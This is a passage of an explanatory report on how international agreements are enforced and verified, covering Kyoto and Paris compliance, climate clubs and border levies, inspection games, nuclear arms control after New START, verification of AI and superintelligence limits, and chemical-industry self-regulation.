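Kyoto's entry threshold, by contrast, ended up giving Russia a veto. The United States accounted for about 36% of the industrialised countries' 1990 carbon dioxide emissions and Russia for about 17%, so when the United States rejected the treaty in 2001, the remaining countries could reach the required 55% only with Russia. Russia had already secured an easy target. It only had to keep its emissions at their 1990 level, and they had since fallen by about a third as Soviet industry collapsed. It ratified in late 2004, a few months after the European Union agreed to terms for Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization.

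On paper, Kyoto had the toughest penalty of the three treaties. A country that exceeded its 2008–2012 limit by 100 tonnes would lose 130 tonnes from its allowance for the next period. It would also lose the right to sell emission permits and have to submit a plan for returning to compliance.

The deduction amounted to a loan at about 5.4% interest a year, because a country would give up 130 tonnes after five years for every 100 tonnes it emitted over its target. A country that missed its next target as well could postpone the deduction again. Countries also negotiated their next allowances and could refuse any they disliked, so a government that expected to lose 130 tonnes could hold out for an allowance 130 tonnes larger. Finally, the treaty required a formal amendment before any penalty could be legally binding, and members never adopted one.

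A country could also leave. Canada had promised to cut its emissions to 6% below the 1990 level, but by 2009 they were about 17% above it. In December 2011 its environment minister announced that Canada would withdraw, saying that compliance would cost about C$14 billion. The treaty required only a year's notice. Canada's withdrawal took effect on 15 December 2012, sixteen days before the end of the period its target covered, and it never incurred the penalty.

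IIASA's *William Nordhaus a new model for climate treaties* (2014) reports a lecture in which the economist William Nordhaus argued that countries abandoned Kyoto as soon as cutting emissions became expensive, and that "there were no penalties for dropping out". Japan and Russia stayed in the treaty but refused targets for the second period, which covered only about 15% of world emissions.

The countries that kept their first-period Kyoto targets all met them, nine by acquiring permits or credits from abroad. Most of the group's overall surplus came from former communist countries whose emissions had collapsed before they signed, so the record overstates the treaty's effect. Kyoto did lead some countries to adopt policies they might not have adopted otherwise, including the European carbon market. But its record provides little evidence about whether the penalty deterred anyone, because the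 one member for which compliance would have been very expensive had left.

### Paris: pledges that governments write for themselves

The Paris negotiators gave up on penalties. Under pledge and review, each government chooses its own pledge and reports on its progress, and every five years the members jointly take stock and submit new pledges. Members must submit pledges but are not obliged to fulfil them, and the compliance committee may help and advise but not punish. The negotiators hoped that public comparison would embarrass laggards and that governments would promise more as they gained confidence in one another.

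Barrett and Dannenberg tested this hope in another experiment with group targets and individual pledges, in which members of some groups also reviewed one another's efforts. The review raised targets and pledges but had little effect on contributions. This suggests that review changes parties' pledges more readily than their actions, though the experiment leaves out some of the pressure that the Paris design relies on, because students playing for small sums don't face voters or newspapers.

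Governments have been late even in submitting pledges. The latest round was due in February 2025, but *The Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025), from the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), found that under a third of members had submitted theirs by the end of that September. Around two thirds of countries had done so by October 2026, according to the UNEP summary republished in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026).

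| Change in world emissions from 2025 | By 2030 | By 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| If countries fully carry out their new pledges | −5% to −8% | −11% to −15% |
| Needed to stay below 2°C | −11% | −24% |
| Needed to return to 1.5°C by 2100 after the smallest feasible overshoot | −18% | −45% |

World emissions in 2025 were 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, about the same as in 2024. Over the past decade, 63 countries cut their emissions by a combined 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 others increased theirs by 7.2 billion. However, Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports that annual emissions growth slowed from an average of 1.7% between 1990 and 2015 to 0.8% since 2016. Nobody can say how much of that slowdown is due to the Paris Agreement. Cheaper substitutes may again explain a good deal of it, since solar and wind power grew faster over the same period than even the most optimistic forecasts.

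Broken pledges explain surprisingly little of the shortfall. UNEP projects 2.8°C of warming by 2100 under current policies and 2.6°C if countries carry out their latest pledges in full, as Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026) reports. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) puts the figures at 2.7°C and 2.6°C. Perfect compliance with the near-term pledges would therefore reduce warming by only 0.1 or 0.2°C. The much larger gap lies between the pledges and the agreed goal of staying well below 2°C. (Climate Action Tracker's estimate falls to 2.1°C if governments also meet their long-term targets, but many of those lack policies to support them.)

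Leaving the Paris Agreement is as easy as leaving Kyoto was. The United States withdrew in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and withdrew again on 27 January 2026. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026), it is also due to leave the underlying UN climate convention in 2027. Climate Action Tracker estimates that removing the American pledges adds 0.06–0.07°C to projected warming. No wave of departures has followed so far. A country whose pledge requires little of it has little to gain by leaving, so broad membership in Paris is weaker evidence of commitment than broad membership in Montreal.

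### Penalising those who stay out

Canada's exit illustrates a general problem with penalties that apply only to members, which is that countries can avoid them by staying outside the treaty. In the five-player game, a fine of 13 tokens is enough to make members contribute, but when the other four players contribute, the fifth gets 52 tokens by staying out and only 40 by joining and contributing. If outsiders also have to pay 13, staying out brings only 39, so the player does best by joining and contributing.

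*When Does Informal Enforcement Work?* reports an experiment on this problem. Participants could free ride either by staying out of an agreement or by joining and breaking it, and they could spend points to punish one another. Letting them punish only those who broke the agreement did not improve compliance, but letting them also punish those who stayed out raised it significantly. Participants were also more willing to spend points on punishment when they could punish both kinds of free rider. Earlier experiments required everyone to take part, which may be partly why punishment worked in them. The results therefore cast doubt on how far those experiments apply to treaties that countries can refuse.

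Governments can't fine a country that has signed nothing, but they can restrict its trade. In Barrett's ten-country game, a country gains 31.5 by leaving a treaty of all ten. Suppose each member imposes trade restrictions that lower an outsider's payoff by 3.5 and don't affect the member's own. The nine remaining members then reduce the leaver's payoff by 9 × 3.5 = 31.5, which cancels its gain. The restrictions also induce countries to join, which a penalty for leaving could not do. A country deciding whether to become the fourth member would get 14 by joining and 15.5 − (3 × 3.5) = 5 by staying out.

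### Nordhaus's climate club

*Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) turned this idea into a proposal. Each member of the club would keep its domestic carbon price above an agreed minimum, such as $25 per tonne of carbon dioxide, using whatever policy it liked. Members would also charge a uniform percentage tariff on all imports from non-members, regardless of how much carbon went into each product. The tariff is meant to make countries better off joining than staying out.

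Nordhaus first calculates what countries would do without a club. A country that considers only its own losses sets its carbon price at the worldwide damage per tonne multiplied by its share of world output. If that damage is $50, a country with a tenth of world output chooses a price of $5. Given countries' current sizes, the average price is only about 12% of the efficient one.

In the same equations, a member's loss from joining is proportional to the square of the gap between the club's carbon price and the price the member would choose for itself. For the country that prefers $5, the gap is $20 if the club's price is $25, $45 if it is $50, and $95 if it is $100. Its loss is therefore about five times as large at $50 as at $25, and about 23 times as large at $100. The tariff it avoids by joining doesn't rise with the carbon price, so as that price rises, any given tariff eventually becomes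 too small to make joining worthwhile.

Nordhaus's full model divides the world into 15 regions, and he uses it to test tariffs of up to 10%. Without a tariff, the only stable coalitions do very little. With a target carbon price of $25, a tariff of a few per cent is enough to bring in every region, and Nordhaus finds that fairly low tariffs secure high participation at prices up to $50. At $100, some regions stay out even with a 10% tariff. Such a club could therefore support a moderate carbon price, but probably not one as high as many scientists and economists now recommend.

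The model assumes that governments pursue national economic welfare and ignores partisan and short-sighted behaviour. It also treats the tariff as automatic, whereas real governments would have to keep charging it to allies and major trading partners for the sake of a climate policy that their successors might not support.

### Retaliation, legality and fairness

Outsiders can retaliate. In the ten-country game, suppose each outsider imposes the same loss of 3.5 on every member. A country considering whether to become the fourth member would escape penalties from three countries but face retaliation from six. It would end up with 14 − 21 = −7, compared with 5 if it stayed out. Joining now leaves a country better off only if at least seven others are already members. If membership is below seven, countries leave until the club collapses, whereas if it is above seven, the remaining countries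 join. A minimum participation rule of eight would solve this, much as Montreal's threshold ensured that the trade restrictions began with most of the market already inside the treaty.

Retaliation is also a practical concern. In 2012 the European Union began to apply its carbon market to foreign airlines. The United States passed a law allowing its government to forbid American airlines to comply, and China held up orders for Airbus aircraft. The European Union suspended the rule for flights to and from other continents before the end of the year.

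The legal objection is that WTO members have promised to treat one another's goods equally and to keep tariffs below agreed limits. The rules allow exceptions for measures that conserve natural resources, but a tariff on all of a country's exports, including those that involve almost no carbon, would be hard to defend on that ground. Nordhaus accepts that the club would need changes to trade law. Those changes would require the consent of some of the countries the tariff is meant to penalise.

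Critics also consider such measures unfair to poorer countries, which have emitted less in the past and have less money to spend on clean technology. A club could exempt them, pay them or give them more time, as Montreal did. But each exemption weakens the incentive to join, and developing countries account for a large and growing share of emissions. Under Montreal, rich countries offered compensation as well as imposing trade restrictions, while Nordhaus's basic scheme has only the penalty.

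### The European Union's border levy

The closest existing measure is the European Union's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism. Since 1 January 2026, importers of iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity have owed a charge on the emissions from producing these goods. Importers will pay by buying certificates, which go on sale in February 2027 at a price tied to the European carbon market. Any carbon price paid in the country of origin reduces the charge.

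The charge starts small because European factories still receive most of their emission permits free. In 2026, the importer of a product made as cleanly as the European benchmark pays for 2.5% of the product's emissions, or €2 per tonne if a permit costs €80. The share rises to 100% in 2034, or €80 per tonne at the same permit price. Importers pay more from the start for products from dirtier factories.

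The levy charges for the carbon emitted in making certain goods, whereas a club tariff penalises a country for staying outside the club. Suppose a country exports €100 billion of goods to Europe, and the levy adds 20% to the cost of €3 billion of them. The charge is €0.6 billion. A uniform 3% tariff would cost €3 billion and would end only if the country joined the club. Exporters can also reduce the levy without any change in their government's policy, by sending their cleanest products to Europe and selling the rest elsewhere. The levy gives governments some reason to tax carbon themselves, since they would then keep the revenue. But its main purpose is to stop European producers from losing business to untaxed competitors, and it is too narrow to keep countries in a worldwide treaty.

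The levy has still provoked the objections that a club would face. Russia opened a WTO dispute over it in 2025. At the UN climate conference in Antalya in November 2026, negotiators failed to agree on a closing pact (Carbon Brief, *COP31*, 2026). *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026), an account published by the campaign group Third World Network, lists the levy among the issues on which developing countries found the draft inadequate. Chatterjee and Kung blame the collapse mainly on the European Union's insistence on a reference to moving away from fossil fuels. Many developing countries were willing to accept the text despite their complaints about the levy.

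### Is high compliance good news?

Countries usually comply with environmental agreements without enforcement, which is puzzling if enforcement matters so much. Victor counted about 140 major multilateral environmental agreements, of which only two had an active procedure for dealing with breaches. Officials also rarely checked countries' self-reported data. Yet where researchers had measured compliance, it was high and often perfect.

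In their 1995 book *The New Sovereignty*, Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that governments seldom sign treaties intending to break them, and that most breaches come from ambiguous wording, lack of money or administrative capacity, and the time that new policies take to work. They thought that penalties burden the countries that impose them, often lack legitimacy and don't help a government that is unable to comply, and that reporting, review, technical help and persuasion work better. This became known as the managerial view.

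George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in 1996 that the good record of compliance reflects shallow promises. An agreement's depth is how far it requires countries to depart from what they would have done anyway. Countries will comply almost perfectly with a treaty that requires almost nothing, so their compliance is no evidence of what a demanding treaty would need.

In Barrett's ten-country game, each country abates one unit without a treaty and ten units under full cooperation. The last column shows what one country gains by going back to one unit while the other nine continue to abate ten.

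| Units each country must abate | What each gains from the treaty | What a lone cheat gains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 8.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 22.5 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 40.5 | 40.5 |

The temptation to cheat grows with the square of what a treaty adds to what countries would do anyway, so deep agreements need much stronger enforcement, as Downs and colleagues argued. But the early steps are the most valuable. A treaty requiring four units achieves more than half of the possible gain, with a ninth of the temptation created by a treaty that achieves all of it. A shallow treaty that everyone keeps can therefore be worth having, provided it adds something.

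Many treaties have failed that test. Victor describes a 1985 agreement in which European countries promised to cut sulphur emissions by 30% within eight years, a target several had met almost as soon as they signed. The United States promoted a 1972 ban on dumping highly radioactive waste at sea after it had already outlawed the practice at home. Under the Ramsar Convention on wetlands, a country can comply by listing one site and making minimal efforts to protect it. Rogelj (2026), a climate scientist who worked on the latest UNEP report, notes that countries on track to meet their Paris pledges have typically set targets that allow much higher emissions than current trends would produce.

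The managerial view fits the Montreal Protocol better. Many poorer countries could not have complied without money and advice, which threats alone would not have provided. Yet the treaty that provided this help also restricted trade with non-members, and Russia responded to a combination of payments and threats. Montreal is therefore stronger evidence for assistance than for doing without penalties. Help also works best for governments that want to comply but can't, whereas Canada could afford to buy permits under Kyoto and chose not to.

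Victor offers a third explanation, that rich democracies keep costly promises because voters, courts and campaigners hold their governments to them. This fits the ozone treaty better than the climate treaties. Canada and the United States, both rich democracies, left climate treaties after elections brought less sympathetic governments to power. Domestic pressure seems to secure compliance fairly reliably when costs are low and the public is frightened, as it was of skin cancer from ozone loss, but less reliably when a policy raises the price of fuel.

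The order of negotiation may also matter. Under both Montreal and Kyoto, governments agreed on targets first and on the consequences of missing them later, when each already knew whether it was likely to miss. Agreeing on penalties at the start avoids that problem, but fewer countries may be willing to sign. Victor imagines a treaty that governments would never agree to, in which they promise to leave their wetlands untouched and forfeit $1 billion in escrow if they don't.

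## How much checking does an agreement need?

A government that has put $1 billion in escrow as a pledge to protect its wetlands risks losing the money only if someone would notice it draining one. Other penalties also depend on verification, which means gathering and judging evidence on whether parties comply. Checking costs money and can expose secrets, so it matters how little checking an agreement needs.

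### The chance of getting caught

Suppose a party gets T by cheating undetected, C by complying, and P if the others catch it cheating. If they catch a cheat with probability q, cheating is worth qP + (1 − q)T on average. Complying is at least as good when

q ≥ (T − C)/(T − P).

In the running two-party game, an undetected cheat gets 5 and a party that complies gets 3. If the other party sees the breach in time to stop cooperating too, the cheat gets only 1. The probability of detection therefore has to be at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. (The patience threshold for the repeated game was the same, because there too the cheat gets a weighted average of 5 and 1.)

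So the agreement can hold even if half of all breaches would go unnoticed. A harsher penalty lowers the required detection probability further, to 0.2 if a cheat who got caught ended up with −5. A bigger prize raises it, just as it raised the patience threshold. Real parties may need a wider margin, since almost a third of members cheated in the student experiment even though its audits should have deterred everyone.

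Detection also has to come in time. Suppose a breach takes six months to complete and inspectors have a 20% chance of spotting it in any month. They have a 74% chance of finding it before it is finished. But if the other party needs three months to respond, only a discovery in the first three months helps. The chance of that is 49%, just short of what the running game requires. Those first three months are the response window, the time in which other parties can still respond effectively to a breach.

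Finally, someone has to act on what the inspectors find. If the other party responds to only 60% of the breaches it detects, it has to detect at least 83% of breaches to deter cheating. If it responds to fewer than half, even perfect detection won't be enough.

### Will the inspector bother to inspect?

The rule treats the probability of detection as fixed, but it depends on whether someone chooses to inspect. Game theorists study this choice in inspection games. Suppose A cooperates and can check on B, which lowers A's payoff by 0.1. If A catches B cheating, both get the payoffs from mutual cheating. A's payoff is listed first.

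| | B complies | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| A inspects | 2.9, 3 | 0.9, 1 |
| A doesn't inspect | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |

If A always inspects, B complies and A wastes money on inspections. If A never inspects, B cheats. In the only equilibrium, A randomly inspects half the time and B randomly cheats one time in ten.

A harsher penalty doesn't reduce cheating here. If B got −5 when caught, A would inspect only a fifth of the time and B would still cheat one time in ten, because B's rate of cheating depends on A's payoffs. But if A can commit to inspecting slightly more than half the time, B does best by always complying, and A's average payoff rises from 2.7 to about 2.95. An independent inspectorate with a fixed budget and schedule could provide such a commitment.

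### Who pays for the checking?

Barrett argued that countries able to deter outsiders from free riding could also enforce compliance among members at no extra cost. In *Enforcing ‘Self-Enforcing’ International Environmental Agreements*, McEvoy and Stranlund (2006) reply that this holds only if countries can observe one another's conduct perfectly and at no cost. In their model, the members of a treaty pay an enforcer to audit them at random and fine those that cheat.

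In Barrett's example, ten countries can each abate one unit at a cost of 2.5, and every unit is worth 1 to each country. A member gains 1.5 by cheating, so with a fine of 3, the enforcer must audit each member with probability 0.5 to deter cheating. If an audit costs 2, each member has to pay the enforcer 1. Membership then costs 3.5 instead of 2.5, so the treaty needs four members rather than three to be worthwhile.

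The extra cost therefore makes the treaty larger and raises the total gain for all ten countries from 22.5 to 26. Each member still gets 0.5, while each outsider gets 4 instead of 3. The extra cost can also make a treaty impossible. If abatement cost 9.5, all ten countries would sign a treaty that needed no checking, but with an extra cost of 1 each, even a treaty of all ten would be worse for them than no treaty. McEvoy and Stranlund add that countries may find it harder to coordinate when a treaty needs more members, and may resent the larger gains of those who stay out.

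Mistakes make checking more expensive. If audits miss 40% of cheats, the enforcer has to audit each member with probability 0.83, each member pays 1.67, and the treaty needs five members. False accusations weaken deterrence too, because a member that might be fined even if it complies has less reason to comply. If the rates of missed cheats and false accusations add up to 100% or more, no fine can deter cheating.

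### Punishing the group when nobody knows who cheated

Sometimes parties can see that someone has cheated but not who. For example, scientists can measure the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere more precisely than they can check one country's emissions. *Cooperation through collective punishment and participation* (Duell, Mengel and colleagues, 2023) tests whether punishing the whole group works in such cases.

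Students played in fixed groups of four for 50 rounds. In each round, a player contributed either 20 tokens or nothing, and each contribution paid 10 tokens to every member of the group. Players saw the group's exact total, but their information about each individual was right only 60% of the time.

Those signals were too inaccurate for individual punishment to deter selfish players. Free riding gained a player 10 tokens. If each of the other three players took 15 tokens from anyone who appeared to have contributed nothing, a free rider would expect to lose 27 tokens, and a contributor would expect to lose 18 because of false signals. Free riding would therefore add only 9 tokens to a player's expected punishment, less than the 10 it gained them.

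Collective punishment took 20 tokens from every member. In one version, the players could commit in advance to automatic punishment if anyone failed to contribute. Under this commitment, if the other three contribute, a player gets 50 tokens by contributing and 40 by free riding. If someone else fails to contribute, the punishment happens regardless, and contributing only adds to the player's loss. The game becomes a stag hunt, in which a player should contribute if there is at least an even chance that the other three all will.

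| Who could be punished | Decision made after contributions | Commitment made beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 29% contributed | 50% contributed |
| The whole group | 30% contributed | 66% contributed |

These figures are for the last ten rounds. Another estimate by Duell and colleagues puts the last of them at 62%. Without punishment, about 34% contributed. Punishing the group made no difference unless the players had committed to it beforehand. Commitment also made individual punishment more effective.

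One randomly chosen member's vote decided whether the commitment took effect, so Duell and colleagues could compare groups with equal support for it. When three of the four members were in favour, 92% contributed if it took effect and 56% if it didn't. With only one in favour, the figures were 55% and 44%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Average earnings in that case were slightly lower with the commitment than without it. In the last ten rounds, players who had access to the commitment earned more than those with no punishment, but they didn't earn more over the whole experiment.

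This method would be risky in a large treaty because compliant members would nearly always be penalized for someone else's breach. If each member independently complies with probability 0.95, all members comply 81% of the time in a group of four, but only 8% of the time in a group of fifty.

### How states count each other's warheads

Nuclear arms control is harder because a successful breach could threaten a state's survival. The United States and Russia have relied on three sources of evidence. Declarations are lists of weapons and their locations that each country gives the other. Inspections let foreign officials check those lists on site. National technical means are a state's own monitoring methods, such as satellites, radar and the interception of signals from missile tests.

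New START, a treaty signed in 2010, combined all three. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. Satellites could count missile silos and submarines, but not the warheads under a missile's nose cone. So the two countries exchanged data twice a year, and each could carry out up to ten inspections a year at bases with deployed weapons. On arrival at a missile base, inspectors learned how many warheads each missile supposedly carried, then chose one missile to check.

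Such a small sample can still deter a large breach. If a country had misreported one missile in ten, ten random checks would have a 65% chance of finding at least one false statement. If it had misreported one in a hundred, the chance would be only 10%.

Missing small breaches may be acceptable. In the United States, collecting evidence is mainly the job of the intelligence agencies, while political leaders judge whether a breach matters and decide how to respond. Paul Nitze, an adviser to President Reagan, set out the usual standard in 1988: the United States should be able to detect any militarily significant violation early enough to deny the other side the benefit of it. Whether a violation is significant depends partly on the limit. Coe and Vaynman (2019) point out in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a complete ban, since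 hidden weapons change the balance of power more when the other side has none.

The response to a violation is often the weakest step. In 2014 the United States announced that Russia had tested a cruise missile banned by the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. Russia denied it and then deployed the missile, and the United States left the treaty in 2019. NIPP (2026), a US defence think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington is typically reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. If other governments expect this reluctance, better satellites will do little to deter them from cheating.

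### Since New START expired

New START expired on 5 February 2026, but its inspections had stopped in March 2020, when the United States and Russia suspended them because of the pandemic. In August 2022, Russia blocked their return. Russia suspended its part in the treaty's transparency process in 2023, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*.

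Russian state media reported that Vladimir Putin had offered to observe the treaty's limits for another year if the United States did the same (Mamrov, *Гатилов*, 2026). Washington wanted a better agreement that included China, according to Kommersant (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). Lewis and Stein mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months (*(Just Like) New START is Over*, 2026). At the end of September there was still no treaty, and the Kremlin said that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026). In November, according to a Russian state outlet, the American, Russian and Chinese leaders agreed at a summit in Shenzhen on the need to reduce nuclear risks (Blinova, *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*, 2026).

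No treaty now gives the United States or Russia the right to inspect the other's strategic weapons, so each depends mainly on its own intelligence. That makes a mutual promise like the one Putin proposed hard to check. The quickest way to break it would be to put more warheads on existing missiles, which satellites can't detect.

### Inspections can help an attacker

States usually don't accept more inspections, even though doing so could avoid some of these problems and arms races are expensive. Coe and Vaynman argue that this is because inspectors also learn things that would be useful in a war. An agreement has to be transparent enough to deter cheating, but not so transparent that the inspecting state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement.

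In the running game, detection needs a probability q of at least 0.5. Suppose inspections that achieve q also reveal enough about the other side's defences that attacking would be worth 1 + 3q to the inspecting state. It gets 3 by keeping the agreement, so it will refrain from attacking only if q is at most two thirds. Any level of inspection that gives a q between 0.5 and 0.67 will work. If inspections revealed twice as much, so that an attack was worth 1 + 6q, q would have to stay below one third and no agreement would be possible. (These numbers are illustrative, but the structure is Coe and Vaynman's.)

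In their model, some agreement would always be possible if inspections revealed nothing except whether a state was complying, even if cheating could succeed quickly and the response would be slow. With perfect monitoring, the inspecting state could start to respond the moment the other began to cheat, so it would be no worse off than with no agreement. But this assumes that complying with the agreement doesn't slow a state's response. A state that had closed its laboratories and lost its specialists would start from further behind.

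Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three sets of cases, which together account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. After the First World War, the great powers limited battleships without any inspections, because the ships took years to build and spies could easily see them. Limits on armies and aircraft would have required inspections, which Britain opposed. The Admiralty feared that inspectors would discover how low its stocks of war material had fallen.

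Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed inspections, almost always at sites connected with Saddam Hussein's personal security. The office that had hidden the weapons programmes also guarded him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him. American officials took his resistance as a sign that he was hiding weapons. Coe and Vaynman conclude that the 2003 war would not have happened without this trade-off between showing that he had no weapons and protecting himself. That may go too far, because it assumes that Washington would have left Saddam in power once it was sure he had no weapons.

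The INF Treaty shows that negotiators can sometimes ease the trade-off between checking compliance and protecting secrets. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that it couldn't accept Soviet inspectors in its most sensitive factories. The final treaty gave inspectors much narrower access. At one missile factory, a sensor could detect whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Another option is a neutral inspectorate that reports only whether a state is complying, but both sides would have to trust it to report honestly and keep out spies.

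Besides the trade-off, political upheaval inside a country can affect how much monitoring states accept, Vaynman argues in a 2026 book. On this account, upheaval can lead rivals that used to rely on informal understandings to add a lightly monitored treaty as a hedge, and rivals that expected deception to take a chance on a treaty with intensive verification.

### When civilian and military technology look alike

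The severity of the trade-off depends partly on the technology. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) assessed 24 military technologies by how easily an outsider can tell military uses from civilian ones, and how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use them. Inspectors need closer access when the uses look alike, and close access reveals more secrets when the technology is widely used.

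| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to recognise** | Long-range missiles since about 1970: treaties with various kinds of monitoring | Warships, aircraft and artillery: treaties that rely on intelligence or restricted inspections |
| **Military use hard to recognise** | Production of nuclear material: treaties with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones, and satellites since about 1970: almost no treaties |

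Nuclear plants that make reactor fuel can also make material for bombs, so only inspectors can tell which a plant is making. States tolerate these inspections because a nuclear plant reveals little about their tanks or aircraft. Anti-satellite weapons are harder to limit. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, and by the 1980s both armed forces and businesses depended on satellites. The superpowers tried three times to ban anti-satellite weapons and failed. Vaynman and Volpe use the term "dead zone" for technologies that, like these, have both peaceful and military uses and are widely relied on. The only treaty they found in this zone, the Biological Weapons Convention, has serious verification problems.

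Technology can move between categories, although its effect is hard to separate from other changes. Talks on freezing the number of long-range missiles failed in 1964, but the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on limits in 1972. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe credit the move of military rockets into underground silos, while rockets for space exploration stayed on open launch pads. Both changes happened in the same few years, so we can't tell from this case which mattered more.

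Vaynman and Volpe put artificial intelligence in the dead zone. They expect that inspectors will be unable to tell military AI systems from civilian ones without examining their inner workings. They also expect states to refuse such inspections, because the same technology will be used throughout their armed forces and industries. They suggest restricting how states use AI rather than what AI they possess, although other states could then respond to a violation only after the damage was done.

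Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, agree about AI in general but think that states could verify a ban on building superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly every mental task. They expect such a project to look different from most civilian AI work, and no economy depends on superintelligence yet, because it doesn't exist. States could also protect their secrets by training the most advanced systems on separate computers from those that run military AI. This argument is strongest if superintelligence requires a separate, recognisable project. If companies could reach it by improving the general-purpose models they already sell, inspectors would again have to tell permitted work from forbidden work, by finding out what developers were doing with their computing power.

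## Do industries keep the promises they make to police themselves?

Firms, unlike states, are subject to courts that can enforce their contracts. But a firm that spends more than its rivals on safety may lose business to them. Some industries have responded with self-regulation, in which firms adopt a common code of conduct that goes beyond the law, usually through their trade association.

### Why firms join, and why the wrong ones might

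In December 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. Industry polls found that most people didn't distinguish between one chemical company and another, so careful firms suffered when others were careless. King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* describes the industry's reputation as a commons, a shared resource that any firm can damage. Jennifer Nash finds that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries the public considers untrustworthy or unsafe.

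Legislators may also decide that a code makes new laws unnecessary. Lighter regulation and a better reputation for the industry benefit every firm in it, including those that don't join. But customers, investors and neighbours can also take membership as a sign that a firm is better run than its rivals, and only members get that benefit.

The signal works only if badly run firms can't easily send it. Suppose membership is worth 5 to any firm, the paperwork costs 1, and meeting the code costs a clean firm another 2 and a dirty firm another 8. If inspectors reliably exclude cheats, clean firms gain 2 by joining and dirty firms stay out. If nobody checks, either kind of firm can join, ignore the code and gain 4. Membership may even be worth more to the dirty firm, because after an accident it can cite the code as evidence that it wasn't negligent. King and Lenox call this cover a "smoke screen".

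Expulsion is a weak deterrent on its own, because an expelled firm loses only what membership brought it. In this example, inspectors would have to catch more than 80% of cheats to keep dirty firms out. If a cheat also had to pay 10, catching 27% would be enough.

### Responsible Care

In 1989 the main trade association of the American chemical industry launched Responsible Care, modelled on a Canadian programme, and required all its members to adopt it. The codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no limits on emissions. A company had to keep reducing its waste but could decide by how much, and might comply by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress. One board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but had never done so when King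 and Lenox published their study in 2000.

King and Lenox tested whether the programme worked anyway, using the emissions that American factories must report to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Their sample covered 3,606 chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They estimated what a plant of the same size and branch of the industry would normally emit, and scored each plant by how far it was above or below that figure.

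In 1990, members were larger and better known than other firms, and they polluted more for their size and sector. They then improved no faster than non-members. In the main estimates they improved more slowly, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between firms or plants. This last test could easily miss a real difference, because it depends on the few firms that joined or left after 1990.

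Toxic emissions from the whole industry fell by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully report large reductions that had nothing to do with the programme. Non-members began to improve faster after 1990, while members continued at their earlier pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn critics' attention to firms outside it. If so, comparing members with non-members understates what the programme achieved.

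Firms that expected their emissions to rise may also have been keener to join, which would make the programme look worse than it was. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to correct for this with factors that predict membership but shouldn't directly affect a plant's emissions, such as whether its owner had belonged to the trade association before the programme existed. Among 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001, membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to equivalent plants outside the programme. The average plant was cutting its pollution by 4% a year, so the increase was equivalent to losing almost four years of reductions.

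The same two economists reached a much more favourable result on accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimates that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69%. Another method of accounting for which firms joined gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. Still, it's plausible that the programme helped with accidents and not with pollution. Members had more reason of their own to follow good advice about explosions, which can destroy a company's own plant, than about routine emissions, which mostly harm other people.

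From 2005, the association required independent auditors to certify every member. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members' plants with others before and after the change and found no discernible average effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents. If the lack of outside checks had been the main problem, certification should have reduced both.

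One explanation is that the auditors checked whether a company had a system for setting and reviewing environmental goals, not whether its emissions had fallen. But certification under the international standard ISO 14001 also checks management systems, and Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash found in 2005 that certified American plants cut their emissions more than others did. Another possibility is that by 2005 members had already made the changes an audit would have prompted.

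### Promising the government instead

Some firms make voluntary promises to a government agency. In 1991 the EPA launched the 33/50 programme, which invited companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 33% by 1992 and by 50% by 1995. The EPA measured the cuts from 1988, so reductions made before the programme began counted towards its goals.

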